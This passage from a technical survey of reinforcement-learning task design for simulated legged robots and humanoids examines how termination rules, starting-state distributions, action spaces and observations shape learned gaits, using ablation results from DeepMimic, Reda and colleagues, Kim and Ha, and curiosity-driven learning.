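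The penalty for termination can also be set automatically. *AGILE* (2026) compared a hand-tuned penalty with one based on the learner's own value estimates, on a task in which a Booster T1 humanoid has to stand up. Over five seeds, fewer episodes ended in failure with the automatic penalty, and results varied less between runs. With this method, a designer doesn't have to tune the penalty for each task but still has to decide what counts as failure.

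### What benchmark ablations cannot show

Most of these experiments measure returns, speeds or counts of falls, and very different movements can produce similar returns. SAC scored about as well on the hopper without termination as with it, but the hopper may have moved differently.

Removing one setting can also understate its importance if another setting has the same effect. After Voelcker and colleagues removed termination from Gym's hopper, it still started upright and its body still couldn't recover from a fall. If either termination or the difficulty of getting up is enough to discourage falling, removing termination alone will change little, though removing both might change a lot.

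Experiments that remove termination can also overstate its importance, because designers tuned the benchmark rewards, and researchers tuned their algorithms, with termination in place. Voelcker and colleagues took their settings from earlier work on Gym's hopper, so MBPO's failure without termination may partly reflect settings that suit the original task. A designer who had planned for no termination might have chosen a different reward that worked just as well.

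Testing several settings in every combination would help with both problems. Qiu and colleagues did this for the fall rule and the time limit on 30 of their bodies, and found that the effect of each depended on the other.

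## Experiments on starting states

Removing termination from Gym's hopper left its starting pose unchanged, but other experiments have changed the starting states. A designer might widen the range of starting states because the robot will have to cope with more situations, which makes those states part of the intended task. Or a designer might choose particular starting states because they help training find a movement it would otherwise miss.

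### A walker that starts on the floor

Rajeswaran and colleagues studied how complex a policy Gym's tasks need. They trained linear policies, similar to those of Mania and colleagues, and slightly richer ones that first pass random mixtures of the observations through a sine function. They compared the results with neural-network scores from the Gym website.

On the walker, the linear policy scored 5,234 and the neural network 5,594. On the humanoid, they scored 6,440 and 6,482. The sine-feature policies beat the networks on five of the six bodies. Linear policies weren't always quicker to train. On the walker, the linear policy needed 36,840 episodes to reach a good score, while the network needed 14,250.

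Rajeswaran and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks. When episodes start from a very narrow range of states and end at a fall, a policy only has to handle states close to one repeated cycle of movement. Their walker walked well from its usual start, but a small push made it fall and it couldn't get up. The swimmer couldn't turn when they changed its heading.

They then redesigned the tasks. In some episodes the walker starts lying on the ground, and the swimmer and the ant start with random headings. The new tasks have no termination conditions. They also made the bodies weaker, heavier or both, partly because a powerful body makes most tasks easy and partly because the weaker ones moved more realistically. The second reason is a preference about style, which they built into the task through the physics.

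The reward had to change as well. Under Gym's usual rule, an episode that began on the floor would end at once, so the height limit had to go. Without it, no term in Gym's formula favoured staying up. The new reward for the walker and the hopper is

reward = forward speed − 3 × (torso height − desired height)² − 0.1 × (sum of the squared torque commands)

The designers had moved the requirement to keep the torso up from the termination rule to a new term in the reward formula. They were still asking for much the same posture.

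The new term is more forgiving than the old rule, because a walker that drops below the desired height can stop losing reward at any time by getting up, whereas termination would have ended all later reward. If the desired height is 1.25 metres, a torso at 0.8 metres, where Gym would have ended the episode, loses about 0.6 per step. A walker that crawls at half a metre per second with its torso 0.4 metres up receives about −1.7 per step before effort is counted, so it would do better to stand still.

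To test robustness, Rajeswaran and colleagues applied a force to the walker and the hopper for half a second and measured how far each travelled. Training had not included pushes for any of the policies.

| Training | Behaviour after a push |
|---|---|
| Termination, upright starts | Beyond a certain force, most policies stop moving |
| No termination, upright starts | Recovers from forward falls but not backward ones |
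| No termination, varied starts | Best results overall |

The middle row is the most informative. A robot learning to move forward mostly falls forward, so when episodes continued after a fall, it practiced getting up from its front. It rarely fell on its back and never learned to get up from there. Varied starting states gave it practice at this but had drawbacks. The linear walker became very consistent but never reached high scores, and the linear hopper sometimes responded to a gentle push by standing still.

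This is good evidence that a policy's abilities depend on the states it meets in training, but weaker evidence that narrow starts explain the success of linear policies. On the redesigned walker task, a linear policy could get up and move forward but had a less efficient gait, while a policy with 500 sine features did best, ahead of the neural network. The starts, termination, reward and physics had all changed together, so the wider starts may not be why the linear policy fell short.

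### Widening the starts and nothing else

Reda and colleagues isolated the starting states. In Bullet's standard tasks, each joint starts within 0.1 radians of zero. They instead drew each joint's angle uniformly from

κ × (lowest angle the joint allows) to κ × (highest angle the joint allows)

A joint that can turn from −1 to 2 radians therefore starts between −0.3 and 0.6 when κ is 0.3, and anywhere in its range when κ is 1. The narrow starts count as κ = 0. They trained with TD3 and averaged ten runs per setting. Most of their results are below, with the score of a policy trained at the test width beside that of one trained only on narrow starts.

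| Body | Width κ in the test | Trained at the same width | Trained on narrow starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 0 | 2,459 | – |
| Walker2D | 0.3 | 2,359 | 644 |
| Walker2D | 0.5 | 1,793 | 199 |
| Walker2D | 0.7 | 1,256 | 61 |
| Walker2D | 1 | 585 | 10 |
| Hopper | 0 | 2,300 | – |
| Hopper | 0.2 | 1,623 | 1,287 |
| Hopper | 0.3 | 1,358 | 761 |
| Hopper | 0.4 | 995 | 397 |
| Hopper | 0.5 | 529 | 326 |
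| Hopper | 1 | 529 | 326 |
| Ant | 0 | 3,422 | – |
| Ant | 1 | 3,139 | 1,647 |
| Half Cheetah | 0 | 2,808 | – |
| Half Cheetah | 1 | 2,002 | 2,118 |

At a width of 0.3, the walker trained on narrow starts scores about a quarter of its usual score. A walker trained at that width scores 2,359, which is 4 per cent below the score for narrow starts. The first walker evidently did badly because it lacked practice with wider starts, which were not much harder in themselves.

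Both walkers do badly at larger widths. Some random poses are probably impossible to recover from, and Reda and colleagues also found that training became less efficient as the range of starting states widened. We can't tell from the scores how much each cause contributes. The comparison also doesn't include tests of the widely trained walkers from the usual standing pose, so we don't know whether their extra robustness comes with worse performance on the original task.

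The starts used in training hardly matter for Half Cheetah, where the scores on the widest starts are 2,118 and 2,002. Reda and colleagues attribute this to the body's natural stability. When the simulator drops it in an odd pose, it settles on the ground and soon reaches much the same state as it would from any other pose. They explain the ant's result the same way, because its score falls by only 8 per cent when the training and test starts widen together. But on wide starts, the ant trained on narrow starts scores about half as much as the one trained on wide starts, so stability didn't protect it.

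The last two hopper rows are identical to the two decimal places given in the original, which suggests a misprint. The trend up to 0.4 doesn't depend on them.

Widening the range of starting states makes behaviour in unusual poses count towards the score, so choosing the range is in effect choosing what the robot has to handle.

Some designers now use a very broad range of starting states. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) trains a legged robot to move and handle objects, and starts each episode with the body 0.2 to 1.3 metres above the ground, leaning by up to 0.5 radians, with every joint at a random angle in its range. The episode ends if the body touches the ground, so the robot practises awkward landings but not getting up.

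A broad range of starting states can also miss the situations that matter. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trains a recovery policy to step in when a robot that is still learning gets into trouble. It randomises the policy's starting states aggressively to imitate likely failures, but constrains them to keep the robot face up, and a learning robot can end up face down. A high success rate from these starts may therefore overstate how well the recovery policy will work in use.

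### Starting in the middle of a backflip

In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) used starting states for a different purpose. They trained a simulated humanoid to copy short motion-capture clips, with a reward at every moment for matching the clip. The reward gives joint angles a weight of 0.65, the positions of the hands and feet 0.15, and joint speeds and the centre of mass 0.1 each. The policy also observes how far through the clip it should be.

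Peng and colleagues also used reference state initialisation, which starts each episode at a random moment of the clip, with the humanoid already in the right pose and moving at the right speed. Their early termination rule ends the episode when the torso or head touches the ground, and they describe it as another means of shaping the reward.

A backflip is hard to learn when every episode starts at the first frame of the clip. A humanoid that jumps but can't land earns less than one that stays on its feet, so early attempts at the jump lower the return. The learner also can't discover that rotating in mid-air earns a high reward until it has managed a well-coordinated take-off, which it has no reason to attempt before it knows about that reward. Starting episodes at random frames removes both obstacles. If a third of the clip is airborne, a third of the episodes begin in the air, and the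 humanoid can learn to land before it can jump.

Walking has no such barrier because the first frame of a walking clip is close to every other frame. A clumsy step also earns some reward, and a slightly better step earns slightly more.

Peng and colleagues tested each rule by removing it. Every test began from a fixed pose and continued after falls. A return of 1 would mean a perfect copy.

| Skill | Both rules | Fixed start, early termination | Random starts, no early termination |
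|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.791 | 0.730 | 0.379 |
| Sideflip | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.355 |
| Spin kick | 0.848 | 0.858 | 0.358 |
| Walk | 0.980 | 0.981 | 0.974 |

The backflip scores make early termination appear far more important than random starts, but they don't show that the humanoid trained from fixed starts never learned to flip. It made a small backward hop and stayed upright, which earned 92 per cent as much as the policy trained with both random starts and early termination. Without early termination, the humanoid could fall over and mime the motion while lying on the floor.

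A reward that compares every joint with a recording of a backflip thus gave a hop nearly the same score as a backflip. The spin kick scored slightly higher with a fixed start, although Peng and colleagues report that humanoids trained without random starts often failed to reproduce the intended movement. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so a gap of 0.01 means little, but the behaviours were consistent when Peng and colleagues repeated runs.

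For the backflip, the starting-state and termination rules both affected learning. The tests used the fixed start and continued after falls, yet the policy trained on random starts scored higher than the one trained on the fixed start, and the policy trained with termination scored higher than the one trained without it. In each case, the policy trained under the test's own rule had missed a better solution.

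### Choosing starts by error or by energy

In later work on motion imitation, *BeyondMimic* (2025) trains humanoids with adaptive sampling, which starts more episodes at the parts of a motion where the policy is doing badly. The paper reports how many training iterations a policy needed before it could complete the whole motion in a second simulator. On two short clips, adaptive sampling cut this number from 3,000 to 1,500 and from 2,800 to 1,800. On three long sequences, policies converged in 8,000 to 10,000 iterations with adaptive sampling but still failed after 30,000 without it, getting stuck at a cartwheel, a spinning jump and a balance.

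The same change in starting states therefore saved training time on short motions and determined whether the robot learned the long ones at all, at least within that budget. For a designer with a fixed amount of computing, the effect on long motions looks much like a change in what the robot can do.

Adaptive sampling assumes that the robot can physically perform the reference motion. Lei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *KungfuAthleteBot*, take their references from videos of martial artists, and a pose reconstructed from video may be impossible for a robot in mid-jump. A sampler that follows errors will keep returning to that pose, because the error there never goes away. They instead choose starts from the reference alone:

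probability of starting at frame t ∝ exp(−max(E_t, E₀))

E_t is the sum of the squared joint and body velocities at frame t, and E₀ is the same sum for the first frame. If two frames both have energies above E₀, the one whose energy is 5 units higher is about 150 times less likely to be chosen as a starting state. Energies below E₀ are treated as E₀, which keeps nearly motionless frames from being chosen too often. Episodes therefore tend to start in the calmer moments before take-off and after landing, whereas *DeepMimic*'s uniform sampling would often have started them with the humanoid in the air.

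Lei and colleagues also start some episodes from random fallen poses, so that one policy learns both to follow the motion and to get up. They use no recordings of people getting up. The fallen starts make recovery part of the task, and penalties for faults such as foot slip and jerky knee movements shape how the robot recovers.

### When a search aid carries intent

If wide starts only add situations to the task, a policy trained on them should do better in those situations but not necessarily from the usual standing pose. If they help the search for a good policy, results from the usual start should improve too, as they did with random starts for the backflip. The walker experiments fit the first explanation, but they didn't include a test from the standing pose, so wide starts may also have helped the search somewhat.

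Some resets help without conveying anything about the desired movement. Wan and colleagues experimented with tasks that never end, including one in which a humanoid had to stand up from the floor. Under one algorithm, its torso stayed low for long periods because the learner didn't explore enough to get out of a poor position. Occasional random resets freed it, even though they only returned it to its ordinary starting state on the floor and never gave it an example of standing. With SAC, resets at the best of three frequencies improved the final reward rate by about 200 per cent.

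Even the timing of resets can affect learning. Modern training often runs thousands of simulations in parallel and updates the policy after a short stretch of each. If they all reset together, one update uses data only from the beginnings of episodes and a later one only from the ends. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Bharthulwar, Tao and Su, 2025) reports that spreading the resets out led to faster learning and better final performance on difficult robotics tasks. It seems odd to call this reward design, since staggering isn't meant to favor any particular behavior.

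Carefully chosen starts are a harder case, especially when paired with a simple reward, because designing the starts can replace some of the work of designing the reward. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, a study of robot arms, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) claim "minimal reward engineering" and use the same five-term reward for every task. A program generates four sets of starts: the gripper away from the object, near it, holding it in the air, and touching it close to the goal. The arm first learned to finish the task from near the goal, then from further away. In simulation it screwed in a table leg 94 per cent of the time, and a narrower range of starting grasps made learning slower and less successful.

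Yin and colleagues argue that these starts don't prescribe a solution, and one result supports them well. In a drawer-fitting task, the starts included firm grasps, but the trained arm didn't use them and instead flipped and pushed the drawer into place. The starts widened the search without determining its outcome, but they were still a large part of why such a generic reward was enough.

Other starting states suggest a technique. *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a four-legged robot to jump without a motion clip. Its designers start episodes in a squat, in flight, just before touchdown, or after landing near the target. They compute the airborne positions and speeds from projectile motion. They favour deep squats early in training and widen the range as the robot improves. For horizontal jumps, robots that start just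 before touchdown already have their paws slightly forward, which the designers say helps the policy learn to brace for landing.

Here a person worked out part of a good landing and put it into the reset code. The policy can still learn to land differently, and if bracing is the best way to land, the starting poses only shortened the search. But if several landings earn nearly the same reward, the paw position in those poses may determine which one the robot learns, just as the starting frame determined whether the result was a flip or a hop. Training a second robot from touchdown poses with its paws in a neutral position would help distinguish these two cases.

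## Experiments on action spaces and observations

In theory, changing the action space or the observations alters the best policy only if the change removes something that policy needs. In experiments on otherwise similar tasks, the effects of such changes have ranged from none to determining whether the agent walks.

### Torques, muscles and target angles

Most motion-imitation policies output target joint angles, a choice that Jammot and Özdil trace to a comparison by Peng and van de Panne. The comparison used a simulated biped, raptor and dog, each moving in a vertical plane. For each figure, separate policies learned to copy short reference motions by commanding joint torques, muscle activations, target joint velocities or target joint angles. Every policy had the same reward and about six days of simulated practice.

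The first number in each cell below is the share of the possible imitation reward that the trained policy earned. The second measures learning speed, also on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Motion | Torques | Muscles | Target velocities | Target angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biped walk | 0.77 / 0.48 | 0.96 / 0.72 | 0.95 / 0.63 | 0.95 / 0.70 |
| Biped march | 0.94 / 0.75 | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.91 |
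| Biped run | 0.90 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.54 | 0.91 / 0.73 | 0.91 / 0.79 |
| Raptor run, from a simulation | 0.73 / 0.51 | 0.97 / 0.63 | 0.96 / 0.81 | 0.99 / 0.93 |
| Raptor run, drawn by hand | 0.61 / 0.38 | 0.95 / 0.73 | 0.87 / 0.70 | 0.95 / 0.84 |
| Dog bound | 0.80 / 0.55 | 0.90 / 0.68 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.93 |
| Dog rear-up | 0.82 / 0.56 | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.75 | 0.96 / 0.87 |

Target angles scored at or near the top on every motion and learned fastest on six of the seven. The size of the advantage depended on the body and the motion. On the biped's run, all four scores were within 0.01 of each other. On the raptor's hand-drawn run, torques scored about a third less than target angles.

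Part of the gap comes from feedback that the PD controller provides and the policy doesn't have to learn. These policies issued 60 commands a second. A torque command stays constant until the next one arrives, but a PD controller keeps correcting the torque in between. When Peng and van de Panne trained policies at lower rates, the torque policies got worse more quickly than those that set target angles or velocities. At a low rate, a torque policy can't reproduce those corrections even with perfect training, so the choice of action space may also change which behaviour is best.

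The easier interfaces also took more design work. Torque control needs no settings beyond the torque limits, which all four versions share. Target angles need 12 hand-chosen controller gains for the biped and 40 for the dog. The muscle models have between 114 and 282 settings, which a search program tuned separately for each body and motion in about 50 hours. Peng and van de Panne judged the muscle-driven movements more natural than the others. They also noted that the reward doesn't capture naturalness well, so some of the style came from the muscle models.

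Reda and colleagues got a less favourable result for target angles on Bullet's standard tasks, where there is no motion to copy. Policies that output target angles often learned faster at first but could end with a lower reward than those that output torques. The walker was the most prone to standing still for its survival bonus, a problem created by the action space. The researchers fixed this by changing the reset distribution, first training the walker from a wider range of starting poses for 180,000 interactions and then returning it to the usual narrow range.

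The two findings are compatible. Reda and colleagues note that a reference motion gives the policy a good default, so it only has to make small corrections. Peng and van de Panne's policies also observed the pose they had to copy, which made a sensible first target easy to find. A body that stands still while the reference walks loses imitation reward, whereas the benchmark gives it a bonus.

The benchmarks, including their rewards and starting states, were also designed around torques. A designer who had started with target angles might have chosen a smaller survival bonus and seen the opposite ranking. The two studies used different learning algorithms as well, so neither ranking can be attributed to the action space alone.

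### Recent work on legged robots and humanoids

Later research mostly supports a trade-off between quick learning and final performance. According to *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier studies of quadrupeds and bipeds found that torque control can eventually earn more reward, but needs a faster command rate to match position control. *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes similar results. Torque control needed more data than position control on both kinds of robot, but it performed better on quadrupeds over a range of gains and transferred better from simulation to real bipeds.

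However, torque control doesn't always catch up. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) cites a comparison in which policies that commanded torques directly never learned to hop.

Jammot and Özdil ran the broadest recent comparison of action spaces on humanlike bodies. They trained armless simulated models of 129 people to copy recorded movements such as walking, running and jumping. The reward also depended on how closely the forces under each foot matched force-plate measurements. Their policy sets a target angle, stiffness and damping for every joint, and can change all three during a movement. It matched both the motions and the forces better than policies that used fixed stiffness and damping, direct torques or simulated muscles.

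Much of the information about the body is built into the action space. The policy never receives a person's height or weight. Instead, the software calculates each joint's base stiffness and damping from the inertia of that person's model, and the policy scales those values up or down. A policy trained on 107 people worked without further training on 22 others and on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. This transfer is impressive, but the calculation of base values does part of the adaptation to each new body before the policy issues a command.

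Some designers combine target angles with direct torques. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes a real G1 that ran 100 metres in 24.3 seconds. Its policy outputs target angles for all 29 joints, plus direct torques for the knees and for the hip joints that swing the legs. The designers kept the stiffness of the knees and those hip joints at 10 to 15 newton-metres per radian, compared with 100 at the other hip joints. They expected direct torque to drive the legs more efficiently than a stiff controller tracking a distant target angle. They didn't test the alternatives, so the race shows only that the combination is workable.

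Other humanoid projects make standing the default. In *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a humanoid climbs a ladder to change a light bulb, an output of zero commands the standing posture. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) also measures targets from a default pose, and scales the output for each joint by

α = 0.25 × (maximum torque)/k_p

where k_p is the joint's stiffness. When the joint is at rest in its default pose, an output of 1 therefore requests a quarter of the maximum torque, whatever the stiffness. This supports the argument of Bronars and colleagues that gains needn't restrict behaviour if the designer adjusts the target range to match. But a trained policy depends on the pairing. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review, warns that a position target is correct only under the gains used in training.

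Whether a simple reward works can also depend on the action space. Yin and colleagues trained robot arms on several tasks with one generic reward, using a policy that commanded the position and orientation of the gripper. Training went substantially worse when the policy commanded joint angles instead. They also left torque limits out of the simulation, because clipped torques made it harder for the policy to learn what its commands would do. The "minimal reward engineering" they describe therefore depended on a well-chosen controller and carefully generated starting states.

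### Torque limits and command rates

Torque limits set how strong a simulated body is. Abdolhosseini (2019), in *Learning locomotion*, multiplied the default limits by factors from 0.6 to 1.6 and trained policies with PPO. Reda and colleagues report that in these experiments stronger bodies earned more reward, while weaker ones got stuck in poor solutions more often and, below a certain strength, failed to walk at all.

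A weak body may be unable to perform the better gaits, which would be an objective effect, or it may be able to perform them but unlikely to discover them. Abdolhosseini's remedy, which gradually tightened the limits towards realistic values during training, helps to separate these explanations. The final motion looked more realistic without a loss of performance, whereas starting with the realistic limits could hinder training. At least some of the damage done by low limits was therefore a learning effect, since a body with those limits could move well once it had learned how.

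The choice of limit still expresses a preference, since Reda and colleagues associate high limits with unnatural movement, which the reward alone didn't prevent.

Reda and colleagues also varied how many simulation steps each command lasts, a setting known as action repeat:

| Body | Steps per command that worked best |
|---|---|
| Hopper and Walker2D | 1 |
| Ant | 2 |
| Humanoid | 3 or 4 |
| Half Cheetah | Little difference |

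Even faster commands might have worked better for the hopper and the walker, but a command could not be held for less than one time step. The humanoid's result is almost certainly a learning effect, because a slower command rate makes no new gaits possible. Holding each command for longer makes random exploration less jittery, which may help a complicated body learn to take a first step.

The learner updated its policy once per command, so a policy with an action repeat of 4 had a quarter as many updates for the same amount of simulated time. The humanoid still did better, but having fewer updates may partly explain why the hopper and the walker did worse.

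### Commands at full strength only

*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether graceful movement requires finely graded torques. On tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, it restricted each motor to its minimum or maximum command, a scheme known as bang-bang control. The suite's walker has six motors, so under this scheme it has only 2⁶ = 64 possible commands at any moment.

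The restricted policies performed about as well as ordinary ones on most tasks, including a running cheetah, a walking dog and a walking humanoid. This held across four quite different learning algorithms, including one that learned from images. Seyde and colleagues published learning curves with four random seeds per setting, but no table of final scores.

Ordinary policies could choose intermediate commands but often settled on the extremes. To check this, the researchers trained a policy restricted to the extremes to copy an ordinary one. The copy did well on every task they tried except the humanoid's, so the ordinary humanoid policy evidently made some use of intermediate torques.

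Control theory explains why extremes are so common. Let a be a motor command between −1 and 1, and let k measure how much a little more of it would improve future reward. When the motor's effect on the body is proportional to a, as it roughly is for torques, the best command at each instant maximises

k × a − (cost of a)

Without an effort penalty, the best command is 1 when k is positive and −1 when k is negative. With a penalty of w × a² on a command a, the best command is k/(2w), up to those limits. Gymnasium's walker has a w of only 0.001, so by this approximation full strength is best unless k is between −0.002 and 0.002. A small effort penalty may therefore have almost no influence on the commands, even though it looks in the formula like a preference for gentle movement.

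Seyde and colleagues found the expected exceptions when effort was penalized. A restricted policy could swing up a pole and balance it, but it kept incurring penalties for large commands when tiny ones would have held the pole still. Penalties also hurt ordinary policies. When rewards were rare and effort was penalized, those policies learned to do nothing and received zero reward, while the restricted policies solved the same tasks.

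The torque limit is a configuration setting that helps shape the learned gait. If a policy always pushes at full strength, the limit sets the size of every push, and the policy decides only direction and timing. The body's inertia then smooths the abrupt commands into a fluid-looking gait, so the fluidity depends on the body and the torque limit as well as the reward.

The experiment is also good evidence for emergence, because the restricted walker learned to coordinate its movements, though not how hard to push. It still had to pick one of 64 commands many times a second without being told which.

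### Gaits from sine waves

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed far more from the policy. Their controller has no neural network and senses nothing. Each joint's target angle follows a wave:

target angle = a × sin(θ + φ) + b

Each joint has its own amplitude a, offset b and phase shift φ. The phase θ advances at a different speed in each half of the wave, and all joints share these two speeds. A PD controller turns the angles into torques. For the walker, this gives 19 parameters, and a search program tried different values and kept those that earned the most reward.

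The scores below come from Gymnasium's tasks, with ten random seeds each. ARS is the linear method of Mania and colleagues. Every method used one million simulation steps, except in the column where the waves used three million.

| Body | Sine waves | Sine waves, three times the steps | ARS | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,235 | 2,130 | 1,241 | 796 | 4,514 |
| Half Cheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 2,195 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
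| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,056 | 2,538 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| Swimmer | 356 | 357 | 267 | 334 | 240 |
| Walker2D | 1,508 | 2,500 | 444 | 1,817 | 3,192 |

PPO's scores for the hopper and the walker are identical, as are their margins of error, so one of them is probably a misprint.

With equal training, the sine waves beat PPO on three bodies and SAC on one. But some of these scores are less impressive than they look. The survival bonus would give about 1,000 points to a walker that stood still for a whole episode. The wave-driven walker scored 1,508, so if it stayed up throughout, it moved at only about half a metre per second. SAC scored twice as much on the walker and four times as much on the cheetah, so learned feedback helped a great deal on those bodies.

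The baseline still produces a rhythmic gait on flat ground with 19 well-chosen numbers and no sensing, so such a gait doesn't show that a simple reward produced sophisticated control. The gait comes mostly from the body, the joint controller and the rhythm. An obstacle course is a much better test, because a fixed wave can't time a jump to suit a hurdle.

The baseline also depends on design choices. Raffin and colleagues chose the controller gains for each body and the range of frequencies to search, and they required every motion to be periodic, which is a strong assumption about what walking looks like. Phase shifts between joints were essential for the swimmer, whose score fell from 356 to −82 without them. They recommend building in this kind of knowledge openly, and argue that general-purpose networks otherwise need carefully crafted rewards and action spaces.

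### Adding and removing sensor readings

In *Observation Space Matters*, Kim and Ha (2020) changed only what the policy observes. They trained SAC on Gym's hopper, walker and cheetah, with ten seeds per setting. They started from readings that a real robot could easily collect: joint angles and speeds, plus the torso's tilt, turning rate and acceleration. On average, policies with only these readings learned worst. Adding the torso's height and linear velocity helped noticeably.

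Velocity was probably the more useful addition. Kim and Ha also wrote a program that tried adding groups of readings and kept those that improved learning. The program chose linear velocity in nine of ten runs on the hopper and all ten on the walker. It chose the torso's position in only one run on each, though that group seems to have included horizontal position as well as height. A simulator supplies linear velocity exactly, whereas a real robot generally has to estimate it, so including it in the observation removes part of the problem.

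Learning slowed significantly when Kim and Ha added the hopper's horizontal position to the observations. The addition harmed only the learning process, because a policy can ignore the extra input.

Another test showed how the policy came to depend on this useless number. Kim and Ha trained hoppers while randomly blanking some of their inputs, then replaced one reading at a time with random values and measured the score:

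| Share of inputs blanked in training | Normal score | Position scrambled | Forward velocity scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1,051 | 1,451 | 529 |
| 1 per cent | 2,685 | 983 | 684 |

With heavy blanking, the hopper scored higher when its position reading was scrambled. With light blanking it scored much higher overall, but scrambling the position cut its score by almost two-thirds. Kim and Ha suspect that a reading does harm only if it looks useful early in training and later proves irrelevant. Distance fits, since a hopper that has gone further has usually earned more reward. Other irrelevant inputs, including a clock and random numbers, made no noticeable difference. Gymnasium's default of leaving out the horizontal position therefore keeps the learner from relying on an input that looks useful only early in training.

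Many other changes had small effects:

| Change to the observation | Kim and Ha (SAC, MuJoCo) | Reda and colleagues (TD3, Bullet) |
|---|---|---|
| Foot or body contacts | Small gain on the cheetah, little effect elsewhere | Removing them hurt the ant; no effect on the final return of the hopper, walker or cheetah |
| Positions of body parts in space | Some help on the cheetah | Humanoid learned faster but ended level; negligible effect on the walker |
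| The previous observation and action | Slight help, mostly with basic sensors | Not tested |
| A clock for the gait | Not tested in this form | Hopper learned faster but ended level; no effect on the cheetah |

The agreement on contacts is useful because the two studies used different algorithms and simulators. Contact sensors are important in many hand-designed walking controllers but are apparently unnecessary for these simple bodies. Reda and colleagues suggest the ant is different because it has six points of contact with the ground.

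Reda and colleagues gave the policy a clock signal to suggest a rhythm, but it only helped the hopper reach its usual score sooner. They took the clock's timing from a controller that had already learned to move, and fed the signal into every layer of the network so that it would affect the policy's output. Their curves show return but not step rate, so the clock may have changed the gait without changing the score.

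Raffin and colleagues added noise to the first number in the observation, which for Gymnasium's walker is the height of the torso. SAC had outscored the sine waves on most bodies, but its performance deteriorated quickly with the noise. When they trained SAC with the noise present, it learned to ignore that number and did well again, so the original policies, like Kim and Ha's hopper, had relied on a reading they didn't need.

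Raffin and colleagues then tested both controllers on a real quadruped about the size of a cat, with eight motors connected to its legs through springs. The policy observed only joint angles and speeds, and commanded target angles 60 times a second. The reward was the distance travelled forwards in five seconds. They trained both controllers in simulation, without randomising the physics, and ran each on the robot ten times.

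| Controller | Speed in simulation | Speed on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Sine waves | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

SAC easily outperformed the sine waves in simulation but barely moved the real robot. It had learned rapid, jerky commands that the simulation rewarded, partly because the simulation didn't model the motors' behaviour. The sine waves produced the fastest walk anyone had recorded on this robot.

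This comparison is a clear example of an unstated preference. The designers wanted smooth commands that wouldn't damage the motors, but the reward for distance didn't include smoothness. SAC could therefore produce commands that weren't smooth, while a slow sine wave is smooth under any reward. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sensing, because the two controllers also differ in the movements they can produce.

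## Training without a task reward

Researchers can test how much a training task contributes apart from its reward formula by replacing the formula with a reward that isn't defined in terms of the task. They can't just remove the formula, because a learning algorithm needs something to maximise. If a robot still learns to balance or walk, the learning algorithm or the rest of the task must be responsible.

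The simplest substitute for a task reward is a constant. In *CIC*, Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave a simulated hopper a reward of 1 per step and nothing else. Such a reward favours staying upright only if a fall ends the episode.

On Gym's hopper, which has such a fall rule, the constant gave a better score on the real task than either of two elaborate methods for learning without rewards. The hopper learned to stand and balance, and it scored about 1,000, which is the total survival bonus Gym gives for standing through a full episode. On the Control Suite's hopper, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the same constant scored close to zero. Laskin and colleagues conclude that ending an episode when the agent loses its balance leaks part of the task's reward to the learner.

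The result on Gym's hopper is more informative than the one on the Control Suite's hopper. The constant reward was bound to fail on the Control Suite's hopper because it gave the learner no reason to prefer any policy. The comparison there is also weak evidence about the rival methods, since the best of them scored only about 3 out of a possible 1,000.

### Curiosity and the end-of-episode signal

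Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, had already noticed the leak. They trained agents on 54 tasks, 48 of them Atari video games, using only a reward for surprise. A neural network predicts a compressed description of the next observation, and the reward is the prediction error:

reward = ‖predicted description − actual description‖²

The predictions improve with practice, so the reward shrinks in familiar places and the agent does better by going somewhere new.

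Burda and colleagues point out that the signal that an episode has terminated can reveal the real objective. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and loses a life by missing the ball. An agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step it is alive, and nothing for hitting bricks, gets a high score because a long game requires returning the ball many times.

They therefore removed the signal. After a death, the learner's target is no longer just the last reward r but

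r + γV(first state of the next game)

Death becomes an ordinary transition to another part of the game. The agents still avoided it. Burda and colleagues attribute this to the fact that death returns an agent to the opening of the game, which it has seen many times and can predict well. In *Breakout*, the pattern of remaining bricks also becomes more complicated during play, and losing the last life replaces it with the familiar full wall.

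Suppose an agent receives a surprise reward of 1 per step in new territory, and after a restart needs 50 steps at 0.1 each to get back there. At a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted return is 100 if it carries on and about 64 if it restarts. Dying therefore reduces the agent's return by about 36, whereas it would lose the full 100 if the end-of-episode signal were left in.

The remaining penalty for dying comes from the reset distribution. Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal, but the agent still returned to the same starting point after each death. If each new game had begun somewhere unfamiliar, dying could have become rewarding.

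Burda and colleagues' curious agents outscored random play in roughly 70 per cent of the Atari games. In some, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, they could do worse. In *Pong*, the rallies grew longer while the score levelled off, so the agent was prolonging the game without trying to win it. The researchers suggest that curiosity works so often because game designers arrange levels to lead players onwards. If so, the layout of the games already provided some of the missing reward.

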